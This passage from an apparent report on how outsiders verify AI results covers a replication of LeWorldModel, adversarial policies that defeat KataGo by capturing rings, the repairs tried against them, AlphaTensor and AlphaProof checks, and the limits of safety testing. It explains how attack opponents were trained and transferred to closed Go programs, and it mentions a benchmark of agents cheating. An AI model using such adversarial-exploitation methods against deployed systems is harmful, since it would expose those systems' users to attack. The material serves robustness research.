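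LeWorldModel did worst, relative to comparable methods, on TwoRoom, which looks like the easiest task. A dot has to move around two rooms connected by a door. LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals, while the other methods reached 97–100%. Maes and colleagues suspect that the task is too simple for SIGReg, which is designed to spread the data over many dimensions.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) checks the TwoRoom results. Singh, an independent researcher, wrote a new implementation and trained it four times on a rented GPU for about $6 per run. The evaluation and diagnostic work took several hundred hours of CPU time on a laptop. The final version reached 94% of its goals, and Singh could read the dot's position from the hidden state slightly more accurately than the original paper reports.

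### How the choice of goal changed the score

Before relying on these results, Singh ran the original team's weights through the same test. Each goal in the test is a picture from a later frame of a recorded episode, and Singh had to choose between two sets of instructions for the settings. The repository uses the picture 25 frames later and allows 50 steps to reach it, while the paper's appendix specifies 100 frames and 150 steps. Singh also tried using the target that the agent in the recording had been heading for.

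| Goal | Steps allowed | Goals reached by the released network |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames later (repository) | 50 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| 100 frames later (paper) | 150 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Target of the recorded episode | 150 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

The 84% and 8% results come from the same 50 episodes, with the same weights and planner. The network did far worse with the recorded targets, even though it had three times as many steps. The recorded targets were further away, at an average of 136 units from the start instead of 46.

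The recordings are part of the problem. None is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead can only come from an episode that ran to this limit. In all but 91 of these 6,056 episodes, the recorded agent failed to reach its target, so the goal picture usually shows where that agent ran out of time. Such goals are still reachable, as a simple program that used the true positions reached all 220 in a sample.

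The 84% is consistent with the published 87%, given that Singh tested only 50 episodes. In another outside test, *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, both with the usual search and with 30% of it. The published score therefore looks sound for nearby goals. The poor result for distant goals depends on reading the appendix's 100 frames literally. If 100 were a maximum, many goals would be closer and the network might do better, but Singh did not test this.

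Singh's results also make it harder to judge a model by its prediction error. The table compares three networks and gives their errors relative to a prediction that nothing moves.

| Network | One-step prediction error | Nearby goals reached | Distant goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.83 | 78% | 80% |
| Released by Maes and colleagues | 0.41 | 84% | 14% |
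| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 26% |

For distant goals, the network with the worst predictions was by far the best planner. The two more accurate networks tended to overshoot. Singh can't say whether accuracy caused this, because they also received three past frames instead of one. Still, choosing a network by one-step accuracy would have led to the wrong choice for distant goals.

### What was difficult when training was cheap

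Most of the difficulty came from details missing from the configuration files, of which Singh found four. The most important was that the model predicts five frames at a time and the original code gives it all five actions, but Singh's first version gave it only one. Without most of the actions that caused a movement, the network's error hardly fell after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After Singh corrected all four details, the error on new data was 36 times lower.

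The correct settings were in the public code, but Singh had twice compared the new program with the configuration files and concluded that they matched. Rerunning the original code would have avoided the mistake, but it would not have revealed that the files were incomplete.

Singh made measurement errors too. To save time on the laptop, Singh tested three of the trained networks in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. A person could barely tell the copy from the original, but as input to the network its images were very different from the training data, so all the planning results were worthless. A separate fault inflated the reported error on new data by a factor of up to 300, and for a week Singh believed that training was failing.

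The paper and the repository also give different training lengths, ten epochs in the paper's appendix and 100 in the repository. Singh used ten because a 100-epoch run was too expensive. At the same rate, it would cost about $60, which is trivial for a laboratory but more than twice what Singh spent on all four runs. Singh's results therefore don't show what the repository's setting would produce.

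Each configuration had only one run, with one random seed. Singh's network succeeded in 94% of 50 episodes and the released network in 84%, but this difference of five episodes could be chance.

Another of Singh's experiments shows the danger of relying on one run. It tested whether planning works better when the goal is in the same room, using a design and a list of 220 episodes that Singh fixed in advance. One network reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% in the other room. If the room had no effect, the probability of such a gap would be less than one in ten million. The corrected network did six points better when the goal was in the other room, a gap that could easily have been chance. Ten training runs of that configuration would have cost about $60, and testing the resulting networks on 50 episodes each would have taken the laptop less than half a day.

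Singh sent four questions to the corresponding author on 31 July 2026 and had received no answer when submitting the paper. No public reply seems to have appeared since. The released files largely settled three of the questions. The shape of the network showed how many past frames it uses, the code confirmed how it handles actions and pictures, and only the repository's test reproduced the published score. The fourth question was how the team had set the learning rate for the released network, which the files don't show.

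## KataGo and the weakness outsiders found in a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, but needs far less computing. David Wu of Jane Street trained it past the level of Facebook's ELF OpenGo in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, and published the code, the networks and the training data. In 2022 researchers used those networks to train an opponent that wins nearly all its games against KataGo running at its usual superhuman strength, although human amateurs can beat that opponent. Several repairs stopped the original attack, but researchers then trained new opponents that beat the repaired programs.

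### How KataGo cut the cost of training

AlphaZero's two training targets, values and move probabilities, benefit from different amounts of search per move. Many quick games are best for learning values because each game supplies only one result, but the network learns little about move probabilities unless each move gets hundreds of simulations. KataGo searches thoroughly on a random quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and it trains only on the positions it searched thoroughly. After the first two days, the limits were 1,000 simulations for a thorough search and 200 for a quick one. That averages 400 per move, so KataGo could play about 2.5 times as many games as with 1,000 simulations on every move.

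Another change concerns unusual moves. AlphaZero and KataGo both add random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A good move may still get a poor first evaluation, and the search then drops it. KataGo therefore gives every move it has tried in the current position a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × N)

Here P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations. In a search of 1,000 simulations, a move with a probability of 2% gets at least six simulations. Most such moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to play them slightly more often. KataGo subtracts the extra simulations before it calculates the training target, unless the search found the move was good.

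The remaining techniques give the network more information. Each layer of an ordinary convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so distant parts of the board affect each other only after many layers. KataGo adds global pooling, which computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. The network also learns to predict the opponent's reply, the final owner of each point and the final score. After a loss, the ownership prediction shows which area of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's input also includes the results of some hand-written Go calculations, such as whether a ladder would capture a group.

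Wu measured the effect of each technique by training for about two days without it.

| Technique removed | Increase in training time to reach the same strength |
|---|---|
| Mixing thorough and quick searches | 1.37 times |
| Minimum simulations, with the later subtraction | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
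| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

These factors multiply to a gain of about 9 times. The first four techniques could apply to other games and account for a factor of 3.6. The last two depend on Go and account for a factor of 2.6.

### Where the 50-fold figure comes from

The headline claim is that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. To calculate this, Wu counted the network calls each program made during self-play and weighted them by the size of the network:

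cost of one call = number of blocks × (number of channels)²

KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels and finished with 20 blocks and 256 channels, so an early call counts as about 1/24 of a late one. Wu had to estimate the number of calls for ELF OpenGo. He multiplied the average game length in Facebook's public training data by 1,600 simulations per move, then subtracted 20% for positions the program had already evaluated.

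The result is nearly the same when measured in GPU time. ELF OpenGo's final network took about 27,000 V100-days and KataGo's took about 513, a ratio of 53. KataGo's whole run used about as much GPU time as three to eight runs of MuZero on a single Atari game.

The 50-fold figure counts only self-play, not the work of updating the networks or any experiments before the main run. It also uses only ELF OpenGo's final network, so if that program came close to its final strength much earlier, the figure overstates KataGo's advantage. The measured techniques explain a factor of 9, which leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspects that some techniques help more in longer runs and that engineering differences account for part of the rest, but he did not have the thousands of GPUs needed to rerun ELF OpenGo. Compared with Leela Zero, the gain was about 10-fold.

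The claim that KataGo became the stronger program is easier to confirm. KataGo won 254 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo in a match with equal time on one V100. Wu could run this match because Facebook had released ELF OpenGo's network.

Volunteers have continued KataGo's training on their own computers since its earlier runs ended in 2020. The project announced a new large network on its website in April 2026.

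### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a program solely to beat it. The program started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it chose its own moves in the usual way but used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

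An opponent that always lost would learn slowly, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, which the project had also published. Whenever the opponent won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they increased KataGo's search in steps from one simulation per move to 131,072.

The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. After only 20 V100-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo had trained under these rules and the researchers had set it to use them, although the wins could look like a technicality because human players would usually settle such a position by agreement. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early and trained a new opponent.

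The second opponent exploits a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It builds a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the opponent slowly encloses from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones for most of this time, but usually doesn't, and the opponent captures the whole ring. Wu hypothesizes that the network follows the ring around without detecting that it has returned to the start, so it counts the same liberties (the empty points that keep a group alive) several times and rates the group as very safe.

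KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, so someone relying on that estimate would get almost no warning.

The table shows the results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule. The opponent used 600 simulations per move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
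| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 simulations. This estimate assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to another, which their own results give reason to doubt, but 4,096 simulations is far above that threshold. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million simulations take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. When the team gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions they had picked from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move every time.

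The opponent's training took 2,223 V100-days. The researchers put this at 14% of the computing behind the KataGo network, and later work revised the share to 10%. An earlier version of the opponent, trained with half as much computing, won 94% of games at 4,096 simulations with the passing rule in force. Most of the training compute went to running KataGo's own deep searches during the practice games.

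The attack took more compute than these percentages suggest. KataGo had trained for years by then, and the attack's 2,223 V100-days is more than four times the compute used in KataGo's original 19-day run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the method for needing compute-intensive tree search and proposes looking for weaknesses without training a new opponent.

### A strategy that people can learn

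The opponent is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

But people can use its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra moves at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations per move.

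The trained opponent did less well against other Go programs. It had practised only against KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People adapted the strategy to other programs more successfully than the trained opponent did. *Adversarial policies in Go*, also on the project's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt as vulnerable to it. Golaxy and FineArt share KataGo's weakness even though they are closed-source and the researchers could not have trained against their networks.

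### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu began to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with these rings. By May 2023 this had stopped the original attack, which won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent for another 1,155 V100-days against repaired networks. The retrained opponent won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing a ring.

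In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who included some of the same researchers, tested three types of repair more thoroughly. They judged each repair by training a new opponent against it. The table gives the results for their strongest ring-capturing opponents.

| Program | Opponent's training compute as a share of the program's | Wins at 4,096 simulations | Wins at 65,536 simulations |
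|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% |

The first two programs had continued Wu's training on ring positions. The December 2023 network also lost 91% of games at 512 simulations to an opponent using the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 more V100-days to adapt an existing opponent to win 75% of games.

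For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents but still lost most games to the last one. A separate opponent, trained with 5% as much compute as KataGo and without meeting the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The repair also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the unrepaired version beat the repaired one in 66% of games. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them, which limited the number of rounds.

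The third repair tested Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks cause the problem. The team trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but had the same weakness. The 467% in the table includes the opponent's earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the opponent to the new program took about 410 V100-days, compared with 563 for training the new program.

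Convolution cannot be the only cause, and self-play is a likely explanation. A program that always plays itself seldom sees these rings, and its opponent misjudges them in the same way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, KataGo's developer points out that the attacks on the nine-round version and the transformer, despite their different names, both still target rings.

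*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the original attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24% against a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The study left newly designed attacks to future work, and every repair that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks. The 24% is therefore weak evidence that the program would withstand an opponent trained against it.

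Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that KataGo can be repaired. Training it against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training it against enough attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of relying on self-play alone.

### Average strength and the worst case

These results don't change KataGo's average strength. It still beats professionals who play normally, as does ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins were good evidence of its strength in such games, but not of how either program would do against someone deliberately looking for a flaw.

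Ratings hide this problem because they give each player a single number. KataGo beats strong amateurs, strong amateurs beat the trained opponent, and the trained opponent beats KataGo, so no set of three ratings can describe all these results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar problem in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart against a program trained to exploit them, although each agent faced only one such training run.

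Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, "human-robust". A program fails it if an observer could pick moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better. KataGo clearly fails, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. "Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's usual results accurately but doesn't guarantee superhuman play in every game.

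Ordinary use had not revealed how serious the flaw was. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the flaw before they trained a program to do so. A long record of successful use may therefore be weak evidence that a system will hold up against people with a reason to make it fail.

### Could outsiders have found this in AlphaZero or MuZero?

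DeepMind's own researchers found that AlphaZero was exploitable. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues used a similar method to train an opponent against an AlphaZero agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move.

Outsiders could not follow this up because the agent was a private replica of AlphaZero. It had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength from chains of other matches. Their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human, which leaves open whether DeepMind had beaten a superhuman program. They could settle that question for KataGo by increasing its search.

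AlphaZero probably also had the ring weakness, because ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero both copied its method and have the weakness. Outsiders would have struggled to discover it in AlphaZero, because the attack on KataGo took about a million practice games and constant use of KataGo's network to predict replies. Once the strategy was known, a skilled player could have tried it on AlphaZero in a few games without access to its weights, but DeepMind never offered the program for public play.

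It is less certain whether MuZero has the same weakness. Self-play may have produced it, and MuZero's learned model may also be unreliable for unusual moves, as He and colleagues found in small agents. An opponent that plays strangely might do even better against MuZero, or it might need a different strategy. Testers cannot train an opponent against the Atari agents, so they would have to look for unusual game situations instead.

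Researchers who train their own MuZero and find a flaw in it have shown that the method can produce that flaw, but not that DeepMind's network has it. Even versions of KataGo differed in their weaknesses, and an opponent trained against one often did worse against another.

### The case for open weights and the risk

Because KataGo's weights are public, researchers could find a serious flaw without asking permission, Wu and other Go programmers could confirm it, and a second study could test the repairs. Wang and colleagues could also look inside the network, where they compared boards that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. A few groups of values in the 26th layer changed sharply between the two boards, and training on ring positions changed the same values. Researchers can also reuse the networks for other tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether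 AI agents cheat, uses one fixed version of KataGo as its Go opponent, so others can repeat the test under the same conditions.

An attacker has the same advantages. Anyone with a copy of the network can practise against it in private, where the developer can't see or limit the attempts. Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could learn an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one, as people did against FineArt and Golaxy. A developer who keeps a program on its own servers has more ways to respond. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the program while attackers are still learning, which would not protect copies already downloaded.

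In Go, the benefits of openness easily outweigh the risk, because the worst outcome is a lost game. The balance is less clear for systems that could cause serious harm, such as the automated trading systems and self-driving cars that Wang and colleagues mention. KataGo's developer had trained against ring attacks for well over a year when 293 V100-days of further work produced a new one. If repairs to a dangerous system were equally slow, publishing its weights would leave its users exposed to attack for a long time. But secrecy did not remove the flaw from FineArt or Golaxy, though it did make the flaw harder for outsiders to find.

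A developer may not need to publish a system in full for outsiders to test it this way. The training method used KataGo's outputs without reading its weights, so a developer could let selected researchers query a closed system in the same way. The researchers would need almost unlimited queries, enough computing power to play about a million games, and preferably access to earlier, weaker versions.

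## AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, whose results can be checked without retraining

Anyone can check some planning agents' results without the agent's network or thousands of GPU-days, both of which researchers needed to find KataGo's weakness. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) found new ways to multiply matrices, and its AlphaProof (2024) wrote proofs for Mathematical Olympiad problems. Training took roughly 11,000 chip-days for AlphaTensor and 180,000 for AlphaProof, but an ordinary computer can verify their results. This check covers only the particular result, not how often the agent fails, how much computing and human help it had, or whether it would succeed on new problems. Claims about risk usually depend on these things.

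### Matrix multiplication as a game

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. This helps most with large matrices, because a program can treat the four quarters of each matrix as the entries of a 2×2 matrix and use the same method again to multiply the quarters.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a one-player game. The board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, which records the products that make up each entry of the answer. For 2×2 matrices it has 4×4×4 positions, with a 1 for each of the eight school products and a 0 everywhere else. On each move the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the board changes:

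new tensor = old tensor − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The symbol ⊗ means that a move subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from the number at position (i, j, k). Each move stands for one multiplication. The list u gives the combination of entries to take from the first matrix, v does the same for the second, and w gives the entries of the answer that use the product. The player loses one point per move and wins by reducing every number on the board to zero. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications, so it corresponds to a win in seven moves.

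AlphaTensor plays this game with AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search. Most of the interesting boards allow more than a trillion moves, so the network proposes a sample of them. The team also trained the network on five million puzzles with known solutions, which they made by adding up randomly chosen moves. AlphaTensor's search uses the average of the best quarter of predicted results from a position, rather than the overall average that AlphaZero estimates, because a single short game is enough for a discovery.

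### Checking Strassen's method by hand

Call the entries of the first matrix a₁ and a₂ (top row) and a₃ and a₄ (bottom row), and label the second matrix b and the answer c in the same way. The correct answer is:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃, c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

Strassen's method computes seven products.

| Product | Multiplied out |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄ |
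| m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | a₃b₁ + a₄b₁ |
| m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) | a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ |
| m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁) | a₄b₃ − a₄b₁ |
| m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | a₁b₄ + a₂b₄ |
| m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | a₃b₁ + a₃b₂ − a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ |
| m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | a₂b₃ + a₂b₄ − a₄b₃ − a₄b₄ |

It then adds and subtracts them:

c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇

c₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₃ = m₂ + m₄

c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

In c₂, for example, −a₁b₄ from m₃ cancels a₁b₄ from m₅, which leaves a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, as required. In c₁, the terms a₁b₄, a₄b₁, a₄b₄, a₂b₄ and a₄b₃ all cancel, leaving a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. The other two entries work out the same way. Because the check uses letters rather than specific numbers, it proves the method for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

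AlphaTensor's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The method consists of 47 moves of 48 numbers each, a total of 2,256 zeros and ones. A program can check it in less than a second on a laptop by confirming 4,096 positions, each a sum of 47 small products. The check must use arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and would fail with ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor also found a method for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

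### What DeepMind released for AlphaTensor

DeepMind released the methods AlphaTensor found, along with a notebook for confirming that the thousands of 4×4 methods are really different. It described the network in pseudocode, but the paper's list of released material includes neither the training code nor the weights. Training took a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing on fourth-generation TPUs. If each copy used one chip, that is about 11,200 TPU-days. The published results came from several runs.

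An outsider can check the 47-multiplication method without retraining AlphaTensor. AlphaTensor also found methods that run faster than Strassen's on a V100 or a second-generation TPU, and those tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Checking these speed-ups takes slightly more effort because it requires the right chip, though only for a short test.

The list of moves proves that 47 multiplications are enough, but not that 46 are too few. Fawzi and colleagues note that AlphaTensor may miss efficient methods because it can only use numbers from a fixed set, such as the integers from −2 to 2. The list also doesn't show how many runs or games failed before one succeeded.

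### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies the same general approach to proofs. AlphaProof writes them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the last.

In AlphaProof, the state is what the proof has established so far and what remains to prove, and an action is a line of Lean code called a tactic. Suppose the agent knows that P and Q are both true and has to prove "Q and P". One tactic splits this goal into two, Q and P, and the agent can then prove each from what it knows. If it can't prove one of them, proving the other doesn't help, so the search concentrates on whichever looks harder. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

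AlphaZero can start every game from the same position, but a prover needs many different problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for the world's best school students. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. The two systems' combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

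DeepMind froze the system before the problems came out, and two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs. These precautions make the result convincing, but AlphaProof did not work under the same conditions as the contestants. Each of its three solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for the whole paper. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, and did not manage to translate one combinatorics problem within the first day. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini language model supplied 500 guesses. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

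None of this help is visible in the finished proofs. Lean would accept the same text whether AlphaProof found it in a minute or a person wrote it.

### What AlphaProof cost and who can use it

AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the Lean problems took another 100,000. A single chip would have needed almost 500 years for both. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. They released pseudocode and two sets of test problems, and mention an interactive tool for outsiders. DeepMind does not appear to have released the trained network.

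The computing used on each problem also matters. The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved from two sets, 258 earlier Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) and 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The last column is the average computing per problem multiplied by 258. With the two largest budgets, AlphaProof generated variants of each hard problem and trained further on them before answering.

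| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved | TPU-days for the whole Olympiad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 0.4 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 129 |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 12,900 |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 129,000 |

Repeating the best Olympiad result would therefore take more computing than AlphaProof's main training. If the developer publishes every proof, outsiders can check the result with less computing by running the proofs through Lean and counting how many problems the system solved. Hubert and colleagues recalculated rival systems' Putnam scores this way from public proofs, but the supplement to their own paper contains only a sample of AlphaProof's proofs.

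A confirmed score on old problems is imperfect evidence of how well AlphaProof would do on new ones. The team kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data, but the web text used in the network's initial training may have included solutions in ordinary language. The 2024 problems avoid this difficulty, but solving three out of five is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

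### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. If a translator accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof that the number is 100, because anything follows from a contradiction. Hubert and colleagues found errors of this kind in a widely used set of test problems and corrected them before using it. Their translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems on the first attempt.

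A reader also has to look for hidden assumptions. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, and AlphaProof's search temporarily adds some for bookkeeping. DeepMind therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that each one used only Lean's three usual axioms.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other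 two depended on it. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error before publication.

Some of the Lean code covers less than the paper it accompanies. According to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the code for about 38 of the 290 results does not even state the main theorem. One manuscript sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never described the code as complete.

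The Xena post also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, which nobody had yet done systematically for these papers. It mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, the guarantee that Lean won't accept false proofs. Public code helps here too, because anyone can rerun it after Lean is fixed.

Later releases have the same gap between paper and code. In December OpenAI posted six manuscripts, with a Lean proof, arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample. Lean accepted the proof, according to a separate build report. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the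 manuscripts also argue that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

To judge how capable the model is, outsiders also need to know about its failures. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and it produced publishable results on roughly 9% of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which outsiders cannot easily convert into chip-days. These disclosures are useful, but outsiders cannot check them or give the model new problems. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, partly because of this unequal access.

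OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per solved problem but did not give the number of failed attempts. If it had tried 1,000 problems at $2,000 each to get these ten, each success would have cost $200,000. A fixed set of problems from outsiders avoids this uncertainty. In February OpenAI had tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. But the answers were ordinary written proofs, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

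### Why most safety claims have no certificate

A single output can prove that a system has a dangerous ability. If a model finds a practical attack on a cipher, others can confirm it by running the attack. But the level of risk also depends on what it took to find the attack, which the attack itself doesn't show. Far more people could find an attack that takes a model one try and $2,000 than one that takes experts, many failed attempts and $100,000. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search for cryptographic weaknesses in July.

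A claim that a system cannot do something is much harder to support than a claim that it can, because it covers every prompt, tool and computing budget. Failed attempts are evidence only about the conditions of the test. With two TPU-minutes per problem, AlphaProof failed on 172 of the 258 Olympiad problems. It solved 27 of those 172 with 12 TPU-hours per problem and no further training, and about 65 of them with 500 TPU-days per problem. A tester who used only the smallest budget and reported that AlphaProof could not solve the 172 problems would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

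Some negative claims can be proved. In 1971 Shmuel Winograd proved that no method can multiply two 2×2 matrices with fewer than seven multiplications, the number Strassen's method uses. The proof can cover every method because mathematicians have defined exactly what counts as one. A programmer can likewise try every sequence of replies to a tic-tac-toe program and so prove that it never loses.

Nobody can prove a claim such as "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon" in the same way. A proof would need exact definitions of help, novice and weapon, and would have to cover anything a user might type and any other tools they might have. Lean could check the reasoning, but people would still have to judge whether the definitions captured the danger, just as they have to judge whether a formal Olympiad problem matches the original.

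Testers therefore rely on samples. If a model produces no harmful answer in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 harmful answers. This estimate holds only if future requests resemble the ones in the test, and people who want a harmful answer will look for requests that don't.

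## What it costs to test today's frontier agents

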